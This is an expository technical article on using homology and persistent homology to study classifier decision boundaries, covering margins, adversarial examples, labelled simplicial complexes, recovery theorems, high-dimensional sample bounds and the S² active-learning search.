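# Homology of Classifier Decision Boundaries and Adversarial Vulnerability

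## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and homology

A classifier is a rule that gives every possible input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier, for instance, takes a picture's pixel values and returns the name of an animal or a digit. Such a rule divides the space of all inputs into regions, one for each label, with boundaries between them. In 2013 researchers reported that the boundaries of deep neural networks can run so close to ordinary inputs that a change too small for a person to notice makes the network give a different answer. Homology is a method from algebraic topology for counting the connected pieces of a shape and its holes, and researchers have used it to measure how complicated a classifier's regions and boundaries are. Whether those counts are also related to the effect of small changes is a separate question, and discussing it requires some definitions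 that are easy to confuse.

### Regions, boundaries and margins

A neural classifier usually computes one score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The decision region of a label is the set of inputs that receive it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), a survey of the field, uses this definition. With only two labels, the network can compute a single score and return one label above a threshold and the other below it, so the boundary is where the score equals the threshold. If inputs have d coordinates, the boundary ordinarily has dimension d − 1, so it is a curve in the plane and a surface in three-dimensional space.

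The margin of an input x is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) write r(x) for the shortest change to x that alters its label, so the margin is the length of r(x).

For example, suppose a classifier on the plane gives each point (x, y) the score 3x + 4y − 5, and labels it "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The decision boundary is the line 3x + 4y = 5. The point (1, 0.6) has a score of 0.4, so its label is "cat". Its margin, the distance to the line, is 0.4/√(3² + 4²) = 0.08. Moving the point 0.1 straight towards the line takes it to (0.94, 0.52), where the score is −0.1 and the label is "dog". A step of the same length parallel to the line takes it to (1.08, 0.54), where the score is still 0.4 and the label is still "cat".

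The score and the margin are different quantities. Ballester and colleagues take a score far from the threshold as a sign that a prediction will survive small changes to the input, which is right when comparing points under one linear classifier. But multiplying the whole formula by ten raises the first point's score to 4 without moving the line, so the margin is still 0.08.

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier changes its label. The point (0.94, 0.52) is one, if a change of 0.1 counts as slight. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also requires the new label to be wrong, and gives the example of a panda picture that looks the same to the human eye before and after the change. The two definitions agree if the original label was right and the change is too small to alter the input's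 true class.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first described adversarial examples in deep networks. A simple optimisation procedure was enough to find them, whereas random sampling around the same picture was inefficient. The paper describes them as low-probability "pockets". The definition of an adversarial example does not require small enclosed regions of the wrong label scattered among the right ones, though this word suggests them. In the example on the plane, the boundary is a straight line that passes near the input and encloses no region.

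### The data, the best boundary and the trained boundary

In a two-class problem, the examples of each class occupy a region of input space, and researchers can study the shape of that region without considering the decision boundary. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), for example, follows the shape of the data through the successive layers of a network and explicitly leaves the decision boundary aside.

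The Bayes boundary separates inputs that are more likely to be red from those that are more likely to be blue, so it is the boundary of the best possible classifier for the problem. The model boundary belongs to one trained network, and retraining moves it. An adversarial example lies across the model boundary from the original input, though a person would put both in the same class.

*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) defines the best boundary as the set of points where the probability densities of the two classes are equal. This is the Bayes boundary only if the classes are equally common. Otherwise the two can differ in topology as well as position. Suppose that red and blue inputs scatter around the origin of the plane in bell-shaped clouds, with standard deviation 1 for red and 2 for blue. Red is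 four times as dense as blue at the origin, blue is denser further out, and the two densities are equal on a circle. If blue inputs are more than four times as common as red ones, blue is the better guess everywhere and the Bayes boundary is empty, even though the densities are still equal on the same circle.

The two boundaries also differ in parts of input space where neither class has any examples. Both densities are zero there, so the equation holds at every point and defines no surface. A trained network still labels every point in these regions, so its boundary may have pieces that correspond to nothing in the data and that no sample of the data would reveal. The same sample of inputs can be used to study either boundary, depending on its labels. Ramamurthy and colleagues use the true labels to estimate the complexity of a dataset and the network's own predictions to estimate that of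 a model.

### Counting holes in a cloud of points

A Betti number counts the pieces or holes of a shape. β0 counts connected pieces, β1 counts independent unfilled loops, β2 counts enclosed cavities, and for higher k, βk counts k-dimensional holes. The table lists Betti numbers for a few familiar shapes. The surface of a doughnut has two independent loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube.

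| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surface of a ball | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surface of a doughnut | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two separate circles | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Data come as separate points, however, and n points on their own form n pieces with no holes. The standard remedy is to join neighbouring points and count the holes in the resulting shape. Ramamurthy and colleagues introduce this method with points scattered close to a circle, which have to be joined to recover the circle.

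Simplices are points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that also contains all the faces of its members, so a triangle comes with its three edges and three corners. We can count the holes in a complex with linear algebra. Ballester and colleagues by default use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, so a sum of edges is a set of edges, and anything that occurs twice cancels. The boundary of an edge is its two end points, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. A set of simplices whose boundary cancels to nothing is a cycle. A cycle that is itself the boundary of something in the complex encloses no hole. βk is the number of independent cycles of dimension k minus the number of independent ones that are boundaries.

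The smallest interesting example is three points joined by three edges. Adding the boundaries of the edges cancels each point, because each appears twice, so the edges form a cycle. No triangle fills this cycle, so β1 = 1. Adding the triangle makes the cycle a boundary and reduces β1 to 0. β0 counts the connected pieces. Two of the edges are enough to connect all three points, and the third joins points that are already connected, so β0 = 1.

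Which points are joined depends on a scale, ε. In the Vietoris–Rips complex, a set of points forms a simplex when every two of them lie within ε of each other. In the Čech complex, it does so when the balls of radius ε/2 around the points all share a point. For three points at distance 1 from one another, the three edges and the triangle of the Vietoris–Rips complex all appear at ε = 1. The edges of the Čech complex also appear at ε = 1, but the three balls have no common point until ε reaches 2/√3, about 1.15, so the complex has a loop until then. The Čech complex represents the union of the balls more faithfully, but the Vietoris–Rips complex is much easier to compute because it requires only pairwise distances.

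No single ε is right for every dataset, so persistent homology uses all of them. As ε grows, the complex gains simplices and loses none, so the complexes form a nested sequence called a filtration. Each piece or loop has a birth, the value of ε at which it appears, and a death, the value at which it merges with another or fills in. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Features that vanish soon after they appear lie close to the diagonal.

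When twelve points are spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.52 apart. Below that scale the Vietoris–Rips complex has twelve pieces and no loop. At 0.52 the pieces join into one and form a loop. The loop dies at √3, about 1.73, when triangles large enough to stretch across the centre enter the complex. The persistence diagram therefore shows eleven pieces at (0, 0.52), one piece that never dies, and one loop at (0.52, 1.73). In the noisy cloud of Ramamurthy and colleagues, the pieces merge at different scales because the spacing is irregular, and the loop appears at about 0.2, when the points have closed into a ring. It is the only loop in the diagram and lasts to the largest scale they examined. One piece and one loop persist, matching the Betti numbers of a circle.

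The rule of thumb is to treat long-lived features as properties of the underlying shape and the rest as noise. It can fail, because a real hole that is small compared with the spacing of the points will leave a short-lived loop or none at all.

### Two circles, and a class that misleads

Ramamurthy and colleagues use a two-dimensional dataset with a small disc of points inside a small ring and, elsewhere, a large disc inside a large ring. Each disc belongs to the opposite class from its ring. A different closed curve separates each disc from its ring, so the decision boundary is topologically two circles. Each circle is one connected piece with one loop, so the boundary has β0 = 2 and β1 = 2.

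The Betti numbers of the boundary can differ from those of the regions on either side. For example, a disc has no loop, but the curve around it is one. Suppose that both discs are blue and both rings are red. The blue class then has β0 = 2 and β1 = 0, while the red class has β0 = 2 and β1 = 2, the same as the boundary. If one class always matched the boundary in this way, one could apply standard persistent homology to each class separately and never construct the boundary. *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018) does analyze each class separately.

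Ramamurthy and colleagues give a counterexample, again in the plane. The blue class has β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, the red class has β0 = 2 and β1 = 2, and the boundary between them has β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. Neither class matches the boundary, so the method would fail even with a rule for choosing between them, such as "take the class with more holes". Data of this kind could consist of a blue disc, a red ring around it, and a second red ring outside the first, with an empty gap between the rings. Red meets blue only at the inner edge of the inner ring, where a single circle separates them. The outer ring adds a component and a loop to the red class but does not affect the boundary. Labelled complexes therefore use only points that lie near points of the opposite class.

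Conversely, classes that look simple individually can be hard to separate because of how they are positioned relative to each other. Leitão, in *Topological Complexity of Decision Boundaries*, remarks that two concentric circles of points are hard to classify because they are concentric, not because they are circles. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, give a sharper example in three dimensions. Two rings each have Betti numbers β0 = 1 and β1 = 1, whether they lie far apart or interlock. A plane can separate them when they are far apart, but Ren and Lim prove that if the rings interlock, no ordinary feedforward network with ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) and layers all three units wide can classify them perfectly, however many layers it has.

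### What changes in high dimension

In the plane, only the Betti numbers β0 and β1 can be nonzero. Image classifiers work in spaces with many more dimensions. A 28 × 28 pixel greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a point with 784 coordinates. A small colour image from CIFAR has 3,072, and a typical input from the larger ImageNet collection has 150,528.

Suppose a ball-shaped pocket of one label is surrounded by another label. In the plane, its boundary is a circle, with one piece and one loop. In three dimensions, the boundary is the surface of a ball, which is still one piece, but any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point, so β1 = 0 and the hole is counted by β2 instead. In d dimensions, the boundary is a sphere of dimension d − 1, whose only nonzero Betti numbers are β0 and βd−1, both equal to 1. So for every d above 2, the pocket adds one to the boundary's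 β0 and nothing to its β1. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the hole would be counted by β783. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) relies on the same fact when it builds spaces with any chosen Betti numbers by joining βk spheres of each dimension k.

Programs that list simplices one at a time cannot feasibly compute β783. The smallest simplicial complex with a hole of that dimension is the hollow simplex on 785 points, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle without its interior. It contains 2^785 − 2 simplices, a number with 237 digits.

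In practice, researchers compute homology only in low dimensions. Ramamurthy and colleagues stop at β0 and β1 in all their experiments on images. Such a method would count a pocket as one more piece of boundary, provided the sample reached it. But it could not distinguish the closed surface around the pocket from a flat sheet that extends to infinity, since both have β0 = 1 and β1 = 0. Such sheets are common, at least before training. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) examined small untrained networks with one hidden layer and found at least one bounded piece of boundary in 8.1% of those with two inputs and only 0.05% of those with four. Methods that compute only β0 and β1 therefore capture little of a boundary's topology in image space.

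Loops that cannot shrink to a point can still exist in image space. To stop a loop from shrinking in d dimensions, an obstacle has to extend through d − 2 of them. A missing ball does not, so the loop can slide around it. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, constructed a region with such a loop as a control for their experiments. The region consists of all points with 3,072 coordinates whose first two coordinates lie in a flat ring and whose remaining 3,070 take any value. A loop around the hole in the ring cannot contract inside the region, so β1 = 1. The region's boundary has an inner and an outer piece, each with one loop, so again β0 = 2 and β1 = 2. In image space, β1 therefore detects a kind of tunnel that extends through nearly all the dimensions.

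### Stretching

Homology does not depend on distance. Stretching, bending or squashing a shape by any amount leaves every Betti number unchanged, as long as nothing is torn or glued together. *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) calls such a change a homeomorphism, a continuous deformation that another continuous deformation can undo. Suppose a decision region is a disc of radius 1 with an input at its centre. The input's margin is 1, and the boundary has β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. Squashing the plane to a hundredth of its height turns the boundary into a thin ellipse and reduces the margin to 0.01, but both Betti numbers are still 1.

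Like distance, curvature is not a topological property, and *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* contrasts it with the number of holes, which is. Ballester and colleagues show a three-label problem in which outliers in the training data gave two of the decision regions odd protuberances, while the third region split into two pieces. Homology detects the extra piece but not the protuberances.

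Persistence diagrams are more sensitive to scale than Betti numbers. If the circle of twelve points doubles in radius, its loop moves from (0.52, 1.73) to (1.04, 3.46) in the diagram, but the number of loops is still one. However, these coordinates are distances among the sampled points, so they don't measure the margin, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

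## Estimating a decision boundary's homology from labelled samples

Counting the holes in a decision boundary requires a complex that follows the boundary, but none of the labelled samples is known to lie on it. In a paper at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ramamurthy and colleagues used the points of one class that lie close to the other class as stand-ins for the boundary. The only earlier topological study of decision boundaries they knew of was their own, which used persistent homology to tune kernel classifiers. The method in the 2019 paper assumes two classes. With more than two, one can compare the classes in pairs, or compare each class with all the others combined.

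### The labelled Čech complex

Take the samples of one class, say red, as the vertices and keep the blue samples for reference. The labelled Čech complex has two parameters, ε and γ. A set of red points forms a simplex if the balls of radius ε around them all share a point, and if each of the red points lies within γ of some blue sample. (ε is now the radius of the balls. In the Čech complex of the previous section the radius was ε/2.)

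The condition on γ applies to each red point separately, so one can discard every red point with no blue sample within distance γ and build an ordinary Čech complex on the rest. One can then compute persistent homology as usual, with γ fixed and ε growing.

For example, suppose twelve blue points are evenly spaced on the circle of radius 0.9 around the origin of the plane, and twelve red points lie in the same directions at radius 1.1. More red points form a dense ring at radius 3. The classes meet along a curve close to the circle of radius 1. The red class on its own has two pieces and two loops. With γ = 0.3, the labelled complex leaves out the outer ring, because its points are at least 2.1 from any blue point. The balls around the remaining red points touch when ε reaches about 0.28 and cover the centre when ε reaches 1.1. Between these values the complex has one piece and one loop,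 like the boundary.

### Complexes that a program can build

To decide whether several balls of radius ε share a point, a program has to find the smallest ball that encloses their centres and check that its radius is at most ε. It would have to do this for every candidate group of points. Ramamurthy and colleagues call the labelled Čech complex computationally intractable and replace it with a labelled Vietoris–Rips complex:

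1. Choose a threshold, and join each red point to every blue point within that distance.
2. Join two points of the same class if they share a neighbour in the other class.
3. Wherever edges join every two points of a set, add the simplex on that set.
4. Raise the threshold, repeat, and record when each piece and loop appears and disappears.

Unlike the labelled Čech complex, this one has vertices from both classes. A point with no neighbour in the opposite class is isolated, and Ramamurthy and colleagues don't count it in β0, because a boundary exists only between classes.

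In the example with the rings, each point on the inner red ring is 0.2 from the blue point in the same direction, 0.55 from the blue points one direction away, and 1.01 from the blue points two directions away. At a threshold of 0.2, the complex consists of twelve separate edges. At 0.55, each of these red points has three blue neighbours, adjacent red points share some of them, and the complex becomes one piece with one loop. At 1.01, two red points a third of the way around the ring from each other share the blue neighbour halfway between them. Three such red points form a triangle across the centre, which fills the loop. The outer red ring does not affect the complex at any of these thresholds.

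The loop disappears well before the threshold reaches the width of the circle, because the program joins points that share a neighbour, and these can be up to twice the threshold apart. The range of thresholds that gives the right answer is therefore narrower than if the program joined points of one class directly.

Computing β1 requires triangles as well as edges, and 2,000 points have more than 1.3 billion possible triangles. Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore limit each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. With this cap, their program computed β0 and β1 for two classes of about 1,000 points each in under a minute, using one core and under 500 megabytes of memory. At large thresholds, the cap may make some features last longer in the diagram than they would in the full complex, because it can remove edges that would have filled a loop or merged two pieces.

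### Local scaling

The plain version of the labelled Vietoris–Rips complex uses the same distance threshold everywhere. If samples are dense along one part of the boundary and sparse along another, a threshold large enough to connect the sparse part may fill in loops in the dense part.

The locally scaled version joins two points zi and zj of opposite classes when

‖zi − zj‖ ≤ κ√(ρiρj).

Here ρi is the distance from zi to its k-th nearest neighbour in the opposite class, and κ is a multiplier that applies to the whole dataset. The program now raises κ instead of the distance threshold. Enlarging a dataset by a factor of ten multiplies every distance and every ρi by ten, so each edge still appears at the same κ. A small circle and an enlarged copy with the same number of samples therefore appear at the same κ.

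The multiplier κ has a natural upper limit of 2. In a dense sample, consider a red point and a blue point directly opposite each other, each at depth D behind a flat boundary. They are 2D apart and each has a ρ of about D, so κ = 2 joins them however large D is. The complex then includes points from deep inside both classes and no longer follows the boundary. Ramamurthy and colleagues stay below this limit, raising κ from 0.5 to 1.5.

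They first compared the two versions on the dataset of two discs inside two rings from the previous section, where the smaller disc and ring are sampled more densely. With k = 5, the scaled version found two pieces and two loops for κ from slightly above 1 to slightly below 1.2. The plain version found each circle at some threshold, but never both at the same threshold.

Their second test has a boundary of 25 circles in five sizes, so β0 = 25 and β1 = 25. The plain version found all 25 loops, but in five groups of five, which appeared at thresholds of about 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, corresponding to the circles' radii. This spread makes it hard to choose a minimum lifetime that separates real loops from noise. In the scaled version's diagram, the 25 loops form a single cluster with similar lifetimes, and the only spurious loop disappears almost as soon as it appears.

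This is a favourable test for local scaling. If loops appear at thresholds proportional to their radii, the larger circles probably have proportionally wider gaps between samples, and local scaling removes this kind of unevenness exactly. The circles also lie in the plane, where a few hundred points can cover a curve thoroughly.

### The recovery theorem

Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that a labelled Čech complex built from enough random samples has the decision boundary's homology. They build on *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2004), which studies unlabelled points scattered on or near a smooth surface. If the points are dense enough, the union of balls of a suitable radius around them can shrink continuously onto the surface, so the union and the surface have the same Betti numbers.

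The required density of points depends on the condition number 1/τ, where τ is the largest distance by which the surface can be thickened on each side without overlapping itself. For a circle or a sphere, τ is the radius. For two parallel sheets, it is half the gap between them, so a gently curved boundary can still have a small τ if two parts of it run close together.

The theorem assumes that the boundary's τ is positive, which excludes sharp corners. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that usually meet at corners, so τ is zero and the theorem does not apply directly. Other results cover wider classes of shapes, but the theorem for labelled complexes does not use them.

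It also assumes that the two classes overlap only near the boundary. Every point where both have positive probability density must lie in a tube of some radius r around the boundary. Classes with Gaussian distributions violate this assumption because their densities are positive everywhere.

For each radius s smaller than r, the ball of radius s around any boundary point must contain at least a minimum positive probability from each class, and this minimum must be the same for all boundary points. This excludes any stretch of boundary where one class has no data.

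Finally, r must be less than (3 − √8)τ, or about 0.17τ.

The required number of samples follows from a short calculation. Cover the boundary with N balls of radius r/2. If each ball contains a red sample and a blue one, then every boundary point has a sample of each class within r. Let m be the smallest probability, over all the balls and both classes, that a single random sample falls in the ball and belongs to the class. The chance that n samples all miss a particular combination of ball and class is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−mn). There are 2N combinations, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 2Ne^(−mn). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

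n > (1/m)(log 2N + log 1/δ).

A circle of radius 1 has τ = 1, so r can be just under 0.172 and the balls have a radius of about 0.086. It takes 37 of them to cover the circle. If m is 0.01, 730 samples give a 95% chance of success.

The radius ε of the balls in the complex must lie between two limits. The 2018 preprint prints the same expression for both, which would leave no room for ε, but the original result of Niyogi and colleagues gives

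½(r + τ − √(r² + τ² − 6τr)) < ε < ½(r + τ + √(r² + τ² − 6τr)).

For τ = 1 and r = 0.1, the square root is √0.41, or about 0.64, so ε must lie between about 0.23 and 0.87. The upper limit makes sense for a circle of radius 1, because a sample displaced inwards by 0.1 lies 0.9 from the centre, so a ball of radius 0.9 around it would reach the centre and the hole could close. At r = 0.17, the limits are about 0.54 and 0.63, and they meet at r = (3 − √8)τ.

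The formula comes from following a line perpendicular to the boundary from a point p on it. Some sample lies within r of p, so the ball of radius ε around that sample covers at least the first ε − r of the line. The union of the balls has the wrong shape only if the line leaves it and then enters another sample's ball further out. The ball of radius τ centred on the line at distance τ from p has no boundary points inside it, so no sample lies within τ − r of its centre. By Pythagoras, a ball that the line enters further out would need a radius greater than √((τ − r)² − (τ − ε + r)²). Requiring ε to be no larger than this gives ε² − (τ + r)ε + 2τr ≤ 0. The two limits on ε are the roots of the left-hand side, which are real only if r is at most (3 − √8)τ.

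*Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues, 2022) obtains the same interval when a single upper bound applies both to the gaps between samples and to their distance from the surface. It also proves that in this case no constant larger than 3 − √8 would work for every shape. The counterexample is a series of flat rings, each sampled by a circle and two extra points. As the balls grow, a false loop at one ring closes only when another has opened at the next, so their union never has the right homology. For samples exactly on a smooth surface, the limit rises to about 0.59τ, but labelled samples rarely lie exactly on a decision boundary.

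The proof in the 2018 preprint has a gap. It applies the result of Niyogi and colleagues to the red points within r of the boundary, but the labelled complex contains every red point within γ of a blue one, where γ = 2r if both classes are equally dense. Some of these red points lie too far from the boundary for the result to apply. For example, suppose that τ = 1 and r = 0.1, and that a red point lies 0.19 from the boundary with a blue point directly opposite, 0.005 from the boundary. The two points are 0.195 apart, which is less than γ = 0.2, so the complex contains the red point even though its distance from the boundary exceeds the result's limit of 0.17.

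*Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions that avoid this problem. If w is the greatest distance from the Bayes boundary at which the classes overlap, then w + γ must be less than (3 − √8)τ, so that every vertex of the complex lies close enough to the boundary. For τ = 1 and w = 0.05, γ must be less than about 0.12. Every boundary point must also have a sample of each class within γ/2, which is less than about 0.06 in this example.

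The estimate can still be correct when these conditions fail. In the rings example, the boundary point midway between two sampled directions lies 0.29 from the nearest red point, well beyond the limit of 0.17, yet the complex has the right Betti numbers over a wide range of ε. The conditions are strict because they guarantee a correct estimate for every boundary with a given τ, including awkward ones.

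The guarantee also covers only the labelled Čech complex, but the experiments use labelled Vietoris–Rips complexes. Attali and colleagues leave open whether their work would help settle the same question for ordinary Vietoris–Rips complexes. The labelled versions also differ from the ordinary ones because they join points through shared neighbours.

### Wrong labels and unknown scales

One wrong label can create a feature that looks real. Suppose a point deep inside the red class is mislabelled blue, with five red points within 0.1 of it and the true blue class about 5 away. With k = 5, the mislabelled point has ρ = 0.1. Its red neighbours have ρ of about 5, because each has only one blue point nearby and its next four nearest are in the true blue class. The scaled version joins the mislabelled point to red points within κ√(0.1 × 5), or about 0.71κ. At κ = 0.5, the start of the usual range,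 it already joins every red point within 0.35, and those red points join one another because they share the mislabelled point as a neighbour. This creates an extra piece with no loop, which is still separate from the true boundary at κ = 1.5. The piece lasts through the whole range, so discarding short-lived features does not remove it.

This violates the theorem's assumption that the classes overlap only near the boundary. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by giving each sample the label that the best possible classifier would choose, which is unknown in practice. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) offers a partial remedy for a related problem by showing that, under several noise models, one can clean a set of unlabelled points even when they do not all lie close to the surface. But a mislabelled point may lie in the densest part of a class, so its position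 does not reveal the error. A true island of two or three blue inputs inside the red class would produce the same complex as two or three wrong labels.

Choosing the scale ε is also difficult because its permitted values depend on τ, a property of the unknown boundary. Attali and colleagues point to methods for estimating τ from samples, but these need points on the boundary itself, whereas labelled data lie on either side of it. The boundary's smallest feature also determines the sampling density required everywhere. If a boundary consists of two distant circles of radius 1 and 10, τ is 1. The small circle needs 37 balls in the calculation above, and the large one needs 367, although its shape is no more complicated.

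Local scaling relaxes this in practice, but the user must still choose k and κ. In experiments on images of digits and clothing, Ramamurthy and colleagues avoid choosing a single κ by summing the Betti numbers over all the values they try. The sum measures complexity and no longer counts pieces or loops, so a high value may come from many features that each appear at only a few values of κ, or from a few features that persist across many.

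### The number of samples in high dimension

For a spherical boundary of radius 1, the theorem requires every point of the boundary to have a sample of each class within about 0.17. Dividing the sphere's area by the largest area of it that one ball of radius 0.17 can cover gives a minimum number of samples for each class. Random sampling would need more, because random points leave gaps in some places and crowd together in others.

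| Dimension of the boundary | Minimum samples per class |
|---|---|
| 1 (a circle) | 19 |
| 2 (an ordinary sphere) | 135 |
| 3 | 925 |
| 4 | about 6,100 |
| 10 | more than 300 million |
| 783 (for 28 × 28 images) | more than 10^600 |

The theorem's calculation uses balls of half that radius, and covering the 783-dimensional sphere takes more than 10^800 of them. Ramamurthy and colleagues' test sets have about 1,000 images per class, too few to meet the condition for a four-dimensional sphere.

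Images of digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the part of the boundary that runs between them may have far fewer than 783 dimensions. That would make the task easier, but the samples could then describe at most the interface between the classes within the region the data occupy, rather than the whole boundary. Even for this interface, the table suggests that the guarantee would be achievable only if the interface had no more than a handful of dimensions.

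A more recent estimator needs less computation but still has the problem of dimension. *The Intersection Euler Characteristic Profile* (Kawamura, Majhi and Mitra, 2026) replaces each class with a union of balls of radius r centred on its points, then computes the Euler characteristic, χ = β0 − β1 + β2 − …, of the region where the two unions overlap. The result is a single whole number for each r, found by adding the Euler characteristics of the two unions and subtracting that of both together. For one red and one blue point at distance 1, the balls are disjoint when r is below 0.5, and the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Once the balls meet, they form one piece, and the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

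This method treats the two classes alike, extends to any number of classes, and avoids the computationally intensive matrix reduction of persistent homology. Kawamura and colleagues also prove that it recovers the right value from dense samples, under conditions that again involve τ. They compare it with mixup barcodes and chromatic complexes, which also measure how classes interact. Mixup barcodes record how the presence of one class shortens the lifetimes of features in another, so exchanging the classes changes the result. Chromatic complexes produce six persistence diagrams from coloured points. Both retain more detail than one number per scale, but require more computation.

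This loss of detail matters for decision boundaries. If a disc of one class lies inside a ring of the other, the thickened classes overlap in a ring, which has χ = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an empty overlap. The method would therefore give zero for the boundary with 25 circles, as it would if the classes never met. The same happens with a ball-shaped pocket in any input space with an even number of dimensions, because the pocket's boundary is a sphere of odd dimension, which has χ = 0. The MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet input spaces in the previous section all have an even number of dimensions. Kawamura and colleagues acknowledge this kind of cancellation and offer a more detailed version based on persistent homology, which distinguishes these cases but requires more computation.

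The running time also grows quickly with dimension. For n points in d dimensions, the worst-case bound is proportional to n^(d/2) log n when d is even. The computation is practical in two or three dimensions, but for 2,000 images of 784 pixels each, n^(d/2) log n has nearly 1,300 digits.

### Where the data lie

When the labels are a trained network's predictions on test inputs, the complex approximates the part of the network's decision boundary that separates test inputs with different predictions. All its vertices are test inputs, so it cannot detect a piece of the boundary that encloses none of them.

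If two networks give the same label to every test input, their labelled complexes are identical at every threshold, because the construction uses only the inputs' positions and labels. A network that labels every test input correctly therefore has the same complex as the dataset. In the digit experiments, for example, the dataset of 0s and 4s has a complexity of 479, and so does the network trained to separate them.

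Suppose one network separates the twelve blue points from the inner twelve red points by the circle of radius 1, giving each point a margin of 0.1. A second network's boundary follows the same circle except for a thin spike towards each red point that stops 0.001 short of it. Every red point now has a margin of at most 0.001, but the sample labels are unchanged, so the complex is too. The second network could also have small pockets of the wrong label between the samples, which would add pieces to its boundary without changing the complex.

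More samples of the same kind would help only if they fell inside the spikes or pockets. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find adversarial examples, so a collection of ordinary photographs is unlikely to contain them. With a trained network, however, one can choose any new input and have the network label it.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) distinguishes three places to examine a network: the whole input space, the neighbourhood of the training data, and the neighbourhood of points sampled near the boundary between the training classes. It notes the difficulties of persistent homology in high dimensions and instead measures the boundary's volume, by estimating the volume of a thin tube around it. The two volumes are proportional if the tube is thin enough. Volume is a geometric quantity, so the spikes in the example would increase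 it without changing any Betti number.

Other methods compute topology from the network's scores. The survey *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues compute the persistence of the set where a model's score is zero. During training, they penalise small pieces and holes that only fit a few points. Swaminathan and Akgün describe sampled complexes as complementary to their own approach, which uses a trained classifier's scores and gradients to examine its decision regions directly.

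## Choosing which points to label

A labelled complex uses only points near the boundary, but the methods described so far start from a dataset in which every point already has a label. This is wasteful when each label requires a specialist's time or a laboratory test. Li and colleagues instead use active learning. They start with unlabelled points and obtain labels one at a time, using the labels they already have to choose the next point.

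Li and colleagues' method has two stages. The first joins neighbouring points into a graph and searches it for neighbours with opposite labels. The second builds the locally scaled labelled Vietoris–Rips complex from the points labelled during the search and computes its persistence diagram. The search finishes before the second stage begins, so it does not use homology. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers had expected the topology found so far to guide the choice of the next point.

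### The S² algorithm

The search uses S², short for "shortest shortest path", an algorithm that Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S2*, devised for labelling the points of a graph. The graph needs only the points' positions. It joins either every two points within a fixed radius or each point to its k nearest neighbours. A cut edge is an edge whose ends have different labels. The samples at the ends of cut edges are called border points here, to distinguish them from points on the decision boundary itself. S² searches for all the border points as follows:

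1. Label a point chosen at random.
2. Delete every edge whose ends are now known to have different labels.
3. Find the shortest path that still connects two points with opposite labels, label the point halfway along it, and go back to step 2.
4. If there is no such path, go back to step 1. Stop when the budget for labels runs out.

For example, suppose sixteen points stand in a row, each joined to the next. Points 1 to 5 are red, 6 to 12 are blue, and 13 to 16 are red. One possible run goes like this:

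| Point labelled | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | random | red |
| 9 | random | blue |
| 5 | halfway from 2 to 9 | red |
| 7 | halfway from 5 to 9 | blue |
| 6 | halfway from 5 to 7 | blue |
| 15 | random | red |
| 12 | halfway from 9 to 15 | blue |
| 13 | halfway from 12 to 15 | red |

The fifth label reveals the cut edge between 5 and 6. Deleting that edge leaves no path between points with opposite labels, so S² goes back to choosing points at random. The eighth label reveals the second cut edge, between 12 and 13. Eight labels chosen entirely at random would include all four border points less than 4% of the time. This run was partly lucky, because only four of the eleven points left after the fifth label could have revealed the second cut edge.

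In a row of points, this is little more than binary search. In the plane, always taking the shortest path also helps because once S² has found one cut edge, the next is usually close by. Take the inner red ring and the blue ring from the previous section, with twelve points each, and join all points within 0.6 of each other. Suppose S² has found the cut edge between a red point and the blue point in the same direction. The next red point around the ring is a neighbour of both, so it lies halfway along a two-edge path between them, and S² can label it next. This reveals another cut edge, and the search continues around the ring, labelling only border points. Dasarathy and colleagues call this unzipping the boundary.

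The result depends on the graph. With a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the two rings split into twelve separate pairs, and S² has to find each pair by chance. A very large radius connects points far from the boundary to points of the other class, which makes them border points too, so S² has to label more points. *GALAXY* (2022), a later paper on active learning, shows one graph that needs at least seven labels and another that needs only two. It points out that Dasarathy and colleagues did not address how to obtain a graph that needs fewer labels.

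### The bound on the number of labels

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labelled Čech complex built from the queried points has the boundary's homology if the number of labels exceeds

log(1/(βα)) / log(1/(1 − β)) + n·N·h·(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1).

Here n is the number of unlabelled points, and α = 1 − √(1 − δ) is the share of the permitted failure probability allotted to the search. The rest covers the chance that the unlabelled points are too sparse near the boundary.

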